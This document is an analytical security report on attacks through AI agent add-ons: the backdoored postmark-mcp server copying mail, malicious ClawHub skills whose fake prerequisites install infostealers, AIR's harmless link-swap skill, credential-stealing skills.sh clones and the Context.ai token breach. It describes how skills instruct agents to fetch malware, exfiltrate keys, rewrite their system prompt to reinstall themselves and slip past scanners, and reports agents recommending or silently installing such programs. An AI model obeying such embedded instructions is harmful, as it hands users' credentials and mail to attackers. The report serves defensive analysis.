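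Comparing releases with npm's `npm diff` command would have exposed the BCC immediately, since it was the only notable difference Snyk found between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. Even someone without much expertise could have questioned why a Postmark tool was sending mail to giftshop.club. Someone who found the package after September 17 could have compared it with the genuine project on GitHub instead.

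ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* repeats Koi's advice to check every update for changes. This is hard to do by hand, since this package had more than a dozen updates in two days and a typical machine has hundreds of packages. Automated comparison is more realistic for a company. Koi sells a product that does this, so it has a commercial interest in its advice, but the product did catch this backdoor.

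Limits on recipients would have stopped the copies without anyone reading code. If an agent writes only to colleagues, a rule could reject mail to any address outside the company. The rule has to cover the BCC field and run outside the MCP server, because the publisher could remove a check from his own code. Such a rule is harder to write for a shop that emails new customers every day. The shop could instead forbid BCC in mail from agents, or have a separate program reject any recipient the agent didn't name.

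An egress allowlist, which lets a program contact only approved network destinations, would not have stopped the theft, because the server only had to contact Postmark, which then delivered the copies. For the same reason, Snyk's advice to block giftshop.club "at egress" works only if the block applies to mail recipients, not just to connections from the user's computer.

Finally, users could have checked Postmark's log of outgoing mail rather than the tool's own log. The extra recipient should have been visible there from the first message. A new user could have sent one test email and checked where it went before giving the tool anything confidential. Existing users could have discovered the theft only after it happened, but they could also have used the log to see which messages had leaked.

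### After npm no longer had the package

Deleting the package from npm stopped new downloads but didn't remove the copies already installed on users' machines, which kept adding the BCC whenever an agent sent mail. Koi exaggerated in saying that all 1,500 weekly downloads were "still compromised", since some people had clean versions and some downloads were never in use, but anyone still running version 1.0.16 or later was still leaking mail. The deletion also meant that these users couldn't get a repaired version through a normal update.

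Postmark said that a malicious actor had impersonated it, that it had no involvement with the package, and that its own API and services were unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. It advised against using any package presented as Postmark's that isn't in its official documentation.

Checking what was official was harder than usual on the day of the disclosure. An early copy of Snyk's article reported that the genuine project had disappeared from GitHub within about an hour. Snyk could not tell whether attackers had compromised that project too until Postmark's statement settled the question.

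Snyk also advised users to replace the Postmark tokens that affected agents had used. This is worth doing even though the published code doesn't steal the token, because a company may have forgotten copies of the tool on an old laptop or in a server image. Once the old token is revoked, those copies can't send mail, so the leak stops. Revoking the token doesn't recover messages already sent to giftshop.club.

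## Malicious skills on the ClawHub registry

In late January 2026, attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw, and within days there were hundreds. The attackers put no malware in most of these skills but claimed that the user had to install another program first, and that program was an infostealer. Some skills posed as tools for Gmail and Google Calendar, so a person who wanted an agent to summarize the day's email could have picked one.

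OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a free AI agent that people run on their own machines and direct through a chat app. They connect it to their email, calendars, notes and WhatsApp, and get skills for it from ClawHub. The Hacker News reported that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. The registry had fewer than 2,000 skills in January and nearly 50,000 in April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

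Snyk's *ToxicSkills* points out that an installed skill inherits the agent's access to the shell, files and stored credentials. A malicious skill could therefore steal data directly, and a few did, but the main campaign persuaded people to run the malware themselves.

### The fake Google skills

Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around February 1. The researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with help from his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

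Seventeen of the 335 skills claimed to connect an agent to Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive. Each was named "google-workspace" followed by five random characters. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counted more than 20 such copies but gives no download figure for them, so it is unclear whether many people installed one. Almost half of the campaign's skills posed as tools for cryptocurrency or prediction markets. Others claimed to summarize YouTube videos, follow finance and social media, or keep software up to date.

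Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) examines another fake, google-qx4. Most of its SKILL.md looks ordinary. It covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Contacts, Sheets and Docs, and lists what the agent should ask the user for, such as the recipient and subject of an email. But under "Prerequisites" the attacker wrote that the skill needed a utility called openclaw-core, which doesn't exist.

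If a user asks the agent to check their Gmail, the agent can find the google-qx4 skill, read its false download requirement and pass on the link. The user might ignore that link on a stranger's web page, but here it comes from their own assistant during a task they requested. ClawHub flagged the skill after researchers warned about it, but clones of such skills often appeared within hours.

A prerequisite alone is not suspicious, since the genuine gog skill also needs a command-line tool, which the user normally gets through a package manager. The fake skills stood out because they sent the user to a locked archive or a command to paste from an unrelated website.

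### What the "prerequisite" installed

On Windows, the user downloaded a password-protected archive from GitHub and opened it with a password from the skill's instructions. The password was meant to stop antivirus scanners from looking inside. On a Mac, the user visited a text-sharing site, copied a command and pasted it into the terminal. The attackers had encoded part of the command, which hid that it fetched a program from their server. Keeping the command on another site also let them change the malware without changing the skill that ClawHub's users and scanners could see.

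Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. (OpenSourceMalware thought that it was probably a new strain of another infostealer, NovaStealer.) Trend Micro's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Used to Distribute Atomic MacOS Stealer* (2026) describes what happened when it ran. The program showed a fake dialog box asking for the Mac's password, then collected:

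- passwords, certificates and private keys from the Apple keychain
- cookies, saved passwords and card details from 19 browsers
- documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, as well as Apple Notes
- the encrypted vaults of KeePass, a password manager
- Telegram and Discord messages
- cryptocurrency wallets

It compressed all this and uploaded it to the attackers' server. The Windows program could also record what the user typed.

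Narrow OAuth scopes offer little protection against this. They would still limit what thieves could do with a refresh token stolen from the keychain, such as gog's. But a stolen browser cookie may let the thieves open the mailbox as the logged-in owner, where OAuth scopes don't apply.

The six malicious skills outside the main campaign worked in other ways. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a hidden line that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Three listed a fake login tool as a prerequisite. The last, a weather skill called rankaj, read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to an outside address. It needed no fake prerequisite because any skill with a script could open that file, an example of ambient authority.

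### Why the counts differ

Later reports give larger figures than Koi's 341, and the largest comes from Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, the work of a Chinese security company. The figures differ mostly because the companies counted different things:

| Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, about February 1 | 341 | Skills on ClawHub at the time of the audit |
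| OpenSourceMalware, February 3 | Over 400 | 28 skills published on January 27–29 and 386 on January 31–February 2 |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | 1,184 | Every malicious package in ClawHub's history, including those already removed |
| Koi Security, February 16 | 824 | Skills found as the registry grew to over 10,700 |

The figure of "over 400" is approximate because some skills may appear in both groups. OpenSourceMalware's author list for the 386 skills includes accounts from the earlier group.

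The 1,184 packages Antiy counted came from only 12 accounts, and two of those accounts published 1,067 of them. Many were near-identical copies under slightly different names. The figure includes rankaj and one of the prediction-market skills, so it isn't strictly the size of the ClawHavoc campaign, although Tencent later used it that way. Most of the packages were no longer on ClawHub that day, so the figure can't be divided by the number of skills there to get a percentage.

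Koi's two figures are easier to compare. The number of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from about 12% to 8% because the registry grew even faster. (A later section covers studies of how common malicious skills are across several registries.)

### Downloads are not victims

Neither the figures above nor the larger download figures show how many machines were infected. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports 7,743 downloads for a skill that posed as ClawHub's own command-line tool. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on February 5, with 14,285 downloads between them.

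A person who downloaded one of these skills still had to install the fake prerequisite or have an agent install it. Some people would have become suspicious, and macOS showed warnings before the program could run.

The download counter was also unreliable. In January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pushed a harmless test skill to the top of the chart by faking its download count, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*. Developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill. In March, Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* described another flaw that let anyone raise any skill's count without logging in. OpenClaw fixed it within a day of Silverfort's report. It is unknown whether the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their own download counts.

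Silverfort tested how far a popular-looking skill could spread by publishing one for managing Outlook mail and calendars and giving it more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill worked as a mail tool, but it also sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. In six days it ran about 3,900 times in over 50 cities. The number of users may be lower, since an agent may use a mail skill many times a day, but the runs show that real users gave their agents a mail tool from an unknown publisher, partly because of the false download count.

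### How the registry responded

ClawHub first responded by letting signed-in users report skills, with up to 20 active reports each, and automatically hiding any skill reported by more than three people. This relied on someone noticing the problem after publication. When ClawHub removed the fake command-line tool on February 3, the attacker uploaded a renamed copy the same day, and it soon had nearly 100 installations.

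Removal was also incomplete. OpenSourceMalware said that it had contacted the maintainers several times but that most of the skills were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub repository. Trend Micro found copies on two other skill sites, SkillsMP and skills.sh.

Later in February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many antivirus engines, would scan every published skill. A language model would also read the whole package, including SKILL.md, and summarize what the skill did. ClawHub would approve skills with a benign result, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would rescan every active skill daily. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", since an attacker can write harmful instructions in plain English without any known malware.

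ClawHub also developed a model-based review, ClawScan, which checks whether a skill's contents match its stated purpose. It was in use by February 17, the date of a verdict on ClawHub's *Skill Scanner* (2026). By June, ClawScan was using results from three other scanners in its verdicts: VirusTotal, a check for dangerous code patterns, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risks specific to agents.

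OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills on June 1, and the three scanners hardly agreed. All three flagged only 468 of the skills. SkillSpector flagged almost half of everything, while VirusTotal flagged about 8%. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. (ClawScan sees VirusTotal's result before it decides, so the 150 is not independent evidence that VirusTotal was right.)

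OpenClaw says the scanners disagree because they look for different things, which seems correct. A tool that can delete files is risky even if its author is honest, and SkillSpector is meant to flag that risk. But ClawScan itself rated 25,504 skills suspicious, or 38% of the total, and people will probably learn to ignore a warning they see that often.

As of late November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* documentation no longer lists VirusTotal as part of an audit. The parts it lists are SkillSpector, ClawScan's own analysis and a scanner from Tencent. Tencent's scanner can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent fixes this.

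### Two verdicts on gog-safety

gog-safety is a skill for building the restricted copies of gog described earlier. In April 2026, ClawHub's *gog-safety* showed "Suspicious" from VirusTotal and "Benign", with medium confidence, from ClawHub's own scanner.

According to ClawHub's scanner, the scripts did what the author described and asked for no credentials. However, they downloaded source code from another project and ran part of it to build the program, so whoever controlled that project could run code on the user's machine. The scanner also flagged that the instructions referred to steipete's project while the scripts used drewburchfield's copy. This has an innocent explanation, since drewburchfield wrote the proposed feature and his copy was the one that contained it.

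Neither verdict is evidence that gog-safety is malicious. Building software from source always involves running somebody else's code, and one scanner may warn about that while another passes it. A user who sees only the two labels can't tell which is right. The written explanation is more useful because it identifies the project to inspect and includes advice to build the program in an isolated environment.

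### Five skills that got past the scanners

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already in use. It found five malicious skills that users could still download:

- **Two assistants for TradingView, a site for financial charts.** An account published both on May 17. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install a different Mac infostealer from a new server. ClawHub's audit had passed one and had no verdict on the other.
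- **omnicogg**, which claimed to connect an agent to services such as Reddit, Spotify and GitHub. It led to Atomic Stealer. The author had hidden the harmful part in a file so large that scanners skipped it.
- **money-radar**, which gave advice on banks and brokers. Before every answer, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time.
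- **letssendit**, which had agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy first at the lowest price, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

The TradingView skills are the most worrying failure, because researchers had already been describing this trick for more than three months. Cohen (2026), in *Anatomy of a Deception*, exposed omnicogg on March 6, when it was 19 days old and had over 5,000 downloads, but it was still available in mid-May.

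money-radar and letssendit raise a different problem. They contained no malware for an antivirus engine to recognize, and the agent simply followed the instructions in the skill. A scanner has to judge whether those instructions serve the user, which is much harder than recognizing a known virus.

Five skills are too few to tell how often the scanners fail, and Unit 42 does not report how many malicious skills the scanners blocked in the same months. Palo Alto Networks also sells products that it recommends against this threat. Still, the findings show that a "Pass" on ClawHub was not enough reason to trust a skill with a mailbox.

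In June, Manifold Security found 23 ClawHub plugins (another kind of add-on for OpenClaw) that outsiders had published under names beginning with "@openclaw/" or "@clawhub/", as the names of ClawHub's official tools do. Even a careful user who checked for the official name would have been misled. HEAL Security notes that some of the plugins could make payments or export an agent's settings. A machine-written news item, DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, reports that there was no evidence of malicious code in the plugins and that ClawHub had removed them all by June 19.

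### Fake tools outside ClawHub

Attackers also distributed malicious skills outside ClawHub. *AgentBaiting*, published in July 2026 by the browser security company Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories belonging to an operation called FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers. Island also found over 600 listings for these on public registries such as Glama and LobeHub, some of which had copied the attackers' installation instructions.

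One of the fakes, gmail-mcp, claimed to manage business email, but its download link led to an archive with malware. Island opened a similar archive, supposedly an MCP server for the data platform Databricks, and found a launcher, a program to run scripts, and a malicious script disguised as a text file, but no server. FakeGit's malware installs StealC, an infostealer that takes browser passwords, active logins, and email credentials.

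Island measured more than 14 million downloads across about 200 repositories from the whole FakeGit operation. Many of these repositories had nothing to do with skills or MCP servers, and the most downloaded one that Island names posed as a library for reading web pages. A download also does not mean that anybody ran the file.

Newer campaigns use the same approach. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found fake versions of popular coding skills in 487 public repositories in November. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of other GitHub repositories). One malicious skill was still on skills.sh and had passed three security audits.

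### Whether agents choose such tools themselves

Island argues that an agent looking for a new capability can find a malicious repository without help from the attacker, and it tested this with three AI products. It asked two of them, Gemini and ChatGPT, for a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini listed a FakeGit repository first, and ChatGPT recommended the same one as the best place to start.

Claude Code did better, but not reliably. Island asked it to find a free skill for writing film-style prompts and explain how to install it. In one run, it recommended a harmless skill but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious files and refused to recommend them.

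These tests show that agents can find and recommend malware, but not how often they do. Island doesn't report how many times it ran each prompt, and it asked for free versions of obscure tools, for which there may be few legitimate options. In the published examples, the agents gave the user a link or instructions and did not install anything.

In Silverfort's test, researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, and it picked the one they had planted. The agent explained that this skill had the highest score, which depended partly on the false download count. This was a single demonstration, and OpenClaw has fixed that flaw, but agents may still rely on other popularity figures that an attacker can manipulate.

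Trend Micro looked at how OpenClaw behaves once it has a malicious skill. With Claude Opus 4.5, it recognized the fake prerequisite and stopped. With the older GPT-4o, it either installed the program silently or kept asking the user to install it. Both models are now out of date, and current ones may be better at spotting this trick.

Researchers have shown separately that an agent can find a malicious tool, that it can prefer that tool to others, and that it can install the software the tool requires. None of these reports documents a real theft in which an agent did all three without the user's involvement. It seems quite possible that this has happened, given how many people let OpenClaw run commands without approval, but the documented campaigns mostly relied on a person to run the malware.

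### What would have helped

Refusing any skill that required a password-protected download or a command pasted from another site was the most useful precaution. It would have stopped all 335 ClawHavoc skills, and it requires no technical knowledge beyond recognizing the pattern. Starting from a known tool's documentation would also have helped, as with postmark-mcp.

Version pinning would not have helped, because these skills were malicious from their first version. A two-week waiting period would have protected users from much of the first wave, which researchers exposed within days, but not from omnicogg, which stayed on ClawHub for about three months.

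Trend Micro recommends running agents in containers, which limit what a program can reach on the machine. A container helps if the agent installs the false prerequisite inside it, but not if the agent passes the command to the user, who runs it in an ordinary terminal on the laptop that holds their passwords. Users who isolate an agent therefore also have to avoid running its installation commands outside the container.

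Deleting the skill isn't enough once someone has run one of these programs. Unit 42 notes that some of the early skills, disguised as automatic updaters, set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers after the skill was gone. Changing passwords isn't enough either, since infostealers take active logins. Island advises disconnecting the machine and using a different computer to revoke its browser sessions, OAuth grants and access tokens.

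## Skills that turned harmful after they had been checked

A careful reader could have spotted the fake Google skills on ClawHub, because the suspicious download was in their instructions from the first day. Other skills are harmless when a reviewer reads them and become harmful later. An agent may use a skill for months after the review, and it follows whatever instructions the skill gives at the time.

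A skill can turn harmful after it has been checked if its author publishes a new version, as happened with postmark-mcp, an email tool that started copying messages to its author. A skill can also send the agent to a web page that somebody later rewrites, as the publisher of money-radar could have done. Rereading the skill's files would not reveal that change.

### AIR's test with a harmless skill

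In June 2026, the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage. The skill interviewed users about their brand and then designed a web page for them with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR went about it:

1. AIR wrote a skill that told the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai. AIR owned that domain. Google's real site is stitch.withgoogle.com.
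2. AIR made the link lead to Google's genuine documentation, so scanners found nothing wrong.
3. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The collection accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the whole collection's stars.
4. It advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
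5. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one that told agents to download and run a script.

Agents that followed the new page ran the script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached, and it reported about 26,000, some on corporate accounts. A criminal's script could have looked for mail tokens instead.

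*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the skill's wording. The skill told the agent to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and not bother the user with technicalities. Hoppe points out that an honest developer would write much the same instructions for new software that is still changing. Only the address was wrong, and few people know the correct address from memory.

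### What others could confirm

The skill's security audits are public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit shown on the registry skills.sh, passed an early copy on April 23 with the risk level "SAFE" and described AIR's look-alike address as "the vendor's domain". On May 2, Gen Agent Trust Hub also passed the copy in the GitHub collection. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage* (2026), from another directory, rated the skill "Low Risk" on May 23 after a review of 295 automated alerts. Some were false alarms in which the scanner had mistaken color codes for weak cryptography.

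Hoppe found the skill still online on September 23, three months after AIR's report. He confirmed that the file contained no malicious code and that its links pointed to the look-alike domain. But the file can't show what was on the linked page in June, so the most important part of the experiment depends on AIR's word:

| Claim | Evidence from outside AIR |
|---|---|
| The file was harmless and linked to a look-alike domain | Hoppe read it on GitHub |
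| The skill passed security checks | Audits by Gen Agent Trust Hub and Skillstore |
| AIR swapped the page, and agents ran its script | None |
| About 26,000 agents sent back an address | None, though many people did install the skill |

skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows about 27,500 installs. This makes AIR's figure more plausible, but the registry counts installations, not agents that ran the script. If both numbers covered the same users, about 95% of installations would have led to a run, which seems high for a free tool that people saw in an ad. The numbers may cover different users, since people could also get the skill directly from GitHub. AIR also had a commercial reason to publicize a large number, because it was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills.

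The weakness is real even if AIR reached far fewer agents. An author can also lose control of a linked page without knowing it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that placeholder domains, which skill authors had used as example addresses, were redirecting some visitors to scams.

### The cloned skills on skills.sh

In August 2026, Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells agent security, revealed a campaign in which attackers changed the skills themselves. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the attackers copied real skills on skills.sh, which Vercel runs, and gave the copies names easily mistaken for those of the originals. They kept the copies harmless while the install counts rose.

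The attackers later added instructions that told the agent to look for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database logins and access tokens, and to send them to the attackers' servers along with details of the machine. Anyone who read the skill in its first weeks would have found an ordinary copy of a useful tool.

In a test, Orca Security's researchers got malicious skills past a marketplace's audits and ran code on users' machines, according to AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026). One of their three methods was to add the harmful part in a later update.

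One family of clones on skills.sh had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* cites that number, but Zenity stressed that it is a count of downloads, not separate victims. People who installed a clone before the attackers changed it got a harmless version and were in danger only if they later updated. Even a harmful copy may have done nothing, because no task called for it, the agent refused, or there were no credentials to take.

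Zenity (2026) reports in its own announcement that one malicious skill had more than 250,000 installs, went undetected for several months and became one of the 150 most popular skills on the registry that hosted it. The announcement doesn't include the number of people who lost credentials.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. As with postmark-mcp, users still had to remove installed copies themselves, and copies could remain in other people's repositories. Anyone whose credentials the attackers had collected also had to revoke them.

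Deleting the skill's folder may not be enough either. One of the other malicious skills Zenity found was written to make the agent change its system prompt (its standing instructions) so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another took the place of Claude's built-in tool for creating skills. A user who has run a skill like these should also check the agent's settings.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

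To measure how well scanners work, researchers need many skills they know are malicious. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 from ClawHub, took 27 from the test files of existing scanners, and had a language model write the other 3,214.

They tested each generated skill by putting it in a container with a coding agent and giving the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Monitoring software recorded the files the agent opened, the programs it started and the addresses it contacted. A skill entered the benchmark if these records contained evidence of the intended harm, such as a connection to the attacker's server, or if a second language model judged with at least 0.7 confidence that the harm had occurred. The first model could revise a failed skill up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers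 examined 300 of these and agreed with every label.

Verification is weaker for skills that attack only through written instructions, because they leave no trace in the system record. The result then depends mostly on how the second model interpreted what the agent wrote. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the harmful instruction and refused it. Two researchers checked the 703 real skills by reading their code and text instead of running them.

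Guo and colleagues then tested 12 configurations of skill scanners on these skills and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. The table shows six of the results:

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
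| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 |

Scanners that use a language model can compare a skill's instructions with its code and its stated purpose. They detect more attacks, but they also flag honest skills that install a helper program or ask for a token. Scanners that look for known signs of malware raise fewer false alarms and miss most attacks. (Eleven tools built for other purposes did no better. One of them detected every malicious skill, but only because it flagged every harmless one too.)

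False alarms matter a lot when most skills are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, Sentry's scanner would flag 98 of them at the rates in the table, along with about 2,300 harmless skills, so only one warning in 25 would be correct.

In Guo and colleagues' detailed results, Sentry's scanner detected 97.6% of the skills that attack through instructions alone. These results don't support the claim in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection. Other scanners did perform worse on malicious instructions than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, detected 99.2% of skills with malicious code but only 74.8% of those with malicious instructions.

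VirusTotal's detection rate depends heavily on the sample. It detected only 21.6% of the whole set but 87.9% of the 703 real skills. Two accounts had published 81% of those, and most led to conventional malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognizing. It detected only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. It also raised very few false alarms, partly because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which used VirusTotal.

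Scanners raised false alarms in two smaller tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, built a scanner that wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless skills in a set of 200. When they ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, it flagged 620. A manual review confirmed 400 of these as malicious, so more than a third of the warnings were wrong or unconfirmed. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, ran NVIDIA's scanner, without a language model, on the 53 skills his firm used. It flagged 39 and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins.

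Attackers can also keep revising a skill until it passes a scanner, whereas the scanner checks the finished package. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways to get past the scanners its researchers tried. According to The Hacker News, those scanners included ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

None of these detection rates measure how well a scanner handles a skill that changes later. MalSkillBench only included generated skills that misbehaved during their test run or at least provoked a refusal. AIR's skill would not have qualified in May, when the page it linked to was still genuine.

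### Recording a hash of the files

A content hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and changing a single character produces a different code. If an agent records a skill's hash when someone approves the skill and checks the hash before every use, it can refuse a version that nobody has reviewed. This would have protected people who installed the skills.sh clones while they were still harmless. However, every bug fix then needs another review, and people who put off the review keep running old code.

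Hashing the skill would not have stopped AIR's test, because the files never changed. An author could include a copy of the documentation in the skill so that the hash covers it too, but the copy would go out of date.

The agent also has to check the code it receives. Plugin marketplaces often pin a plugin to a commit, a saved state of a code repository identified by a hash. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents requested the approved commit but didn't verify that they had received it, so someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. AIR says that a marketplace can't fully fix this and that users have to update their agents. The report also promotes AIR's own marketplace product by saying it was unaffected.

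### Banning remote instructions

A registry could reject every skill that tells the agent to follow instructions from a web page, which would have blocked AIR's skill. The Hacker News notes that Anthropic already warns about skills that fetch outside content, because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

A ban would affect many existing tools. AIR counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that relied on instructions from outside sources it considered untrusted. Many of these add-ons probably just link to documentation. A ban would also leave gaps, since the software packages a skill installs can change too, and an agent may find a harmful page through its own web search.

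A milder rule would let agents read outside pages but make them ask the user before installing or running anything from them. AIR's users would then have had a chance to notice the address, although someone who has never used Stitch might well approve the request. A list of approved sites would have worked better in this case, because Google's domain would be on it and AIR's would not. But somebody has to maintain the list, and it blocks any legitimate site that is missing from it.

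### Scanning again

Registries can also scan skills repeatedly, as ClawHub does every day. Repeated scans may find harmful instructions that an author adds later, including those in the skills.sh clones. Finding these instructions helps people who already have the skill only if the registry can warn them or disable their copies. An attacker can also steal data before the next scan.

Repeated scans also need a scanner with a false alarm rate that people can tolerate. At AI-Infra-Guard's rate, more than 10,000 of the 67,453 skills that OpenClaw assessed in June would carry a false warning.

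A scanner that reads only the skill's files would still have missed the change in AIR's test. To catch it, the scanner would also have to open every link, and even then a website can show a scanner one page and an agent another. Ahmed describes scam sites that were hidden from some visitors in this way.

### Running the skill in a test environment

Zenity's free service, AI Total, checks a skill by running it instead of reading it. A live agent uses the skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials and files, while the service records the sites contacted, packages installed and files opened. If a web design skill opens a fake SSH key and then contacts an unknown server, that behavior is a reason to distrust it, however harmless its description sounds.

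This takes longer than reading files. Guo and colleagues allowed up to six minutes per run. At that limit, running each of the 67,453 skills once would take about 281 days of machine time. A large registry could spread this over many machines, but it would still have to pay for the language model and repeat the run whenever a skill changed.

A clean test result is also limited evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a test may never trigger the harmful behavior, and that some malware detects a test environment and does nothing there. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, every skill was meant to cause harm, yet about a quarter of those that relied on written instructions never passed verification. A test also can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet. If Zenity had run AIR's skill in May, the agent would presumably have read Google's genuine documentation and installed the real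 kit.

### Keeping a private copy

Hashes and a ban on remote instructions work best together, because each covers a change that the other misses. A user can get most of the benefit without waiting for registries to adopt these measures by choosing a skill that contains all its own instructions, reading it, saving a copy and turning off automatic updates. Trail of Bits suggests that organizations can do something similar by controlling where skills come from and who may approve them. Hoppe goes further and recommends that users write their own skills.

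That advice is realistic for a skill that summarizes the day's mail and meetings, since the skill can be a page of plain instructions telling the agent which commands to run. The command-line tool it calls still comes from someone else, so the user has to pin that tool's version too.

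## Context.ai and the stolen access token at Vercel

A user can save and read a copy of a skill, but not of a service that runs on its maker's servers. In spring 2026, an attacker broke into one such service, Context.ai, and stole tokens that gave the service access to its users' accounts. The attacker used one token to get into the work account of an employee at Vercel, the hosting company that runs skills.sh, and from there reached secrets that Vercel's customers had stored. Nobody has accused Context.ai of malice, and the tokens would have been there to steal even if its product had worked exactly as promised.

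The product was AI Office Suite, which Context.ai launched in June 2025. People used its agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), that feature relied on another company's service, which Context.ai doesn't name. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

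### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Some steps in the attack are better established than others:

| Step | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An infostealer infects a Context.ai employee's computer | February 2026 | Reported by the security company Hudson Rock |
| An intruder enters Context.ai's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service | Detected in March | Confirmed by Context.ai |
| The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens | Before Context.ai shut those systems down | "Likely", according to Context.ai |
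| One token carries a Vercel employee's "Allow All" grant | Granted before the theft | Reported by Context.ai; Vercel confirms only that the employee used the tool |
| The attacker takes over the employee's Google Workspace account | Not disclosed | Confirmed by Vercel |
| The attacker enters the employee's Vercel account, then internal systems, and decrypts customers' environment variables | Disclosed April 19 | Confirmed by Vercel |
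| The attacker also takes source code, employee records, and GitHub and npm tokens | Not known | Claimed only by someone selling the data |

The break-in at Context.ai probably began with an infostealer infection, but this is unproven. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* describes records from a computer whose user had been downloading cheat scripts for the game Roblox. The infostealer, Lumma, took logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock considers the link "highly probable" because this was the only infection at Context.ai in its database and it happened a month before the break-in. But the logins Hudson Rock names don't include one for AWS, so it is unclear how the intruder got from that computer to the tokens.

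Other accounts disagree about how certain the link to an infostealer infection is. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls it unconfirmed, while Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks the infection as confirmed. Trend Micro cites Context.ai's April 19 statement as one of its sources, but that statement doesn't mention an infostealer. Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On April 21 it corrected the start to February 2026, which reduced that time to about two months.

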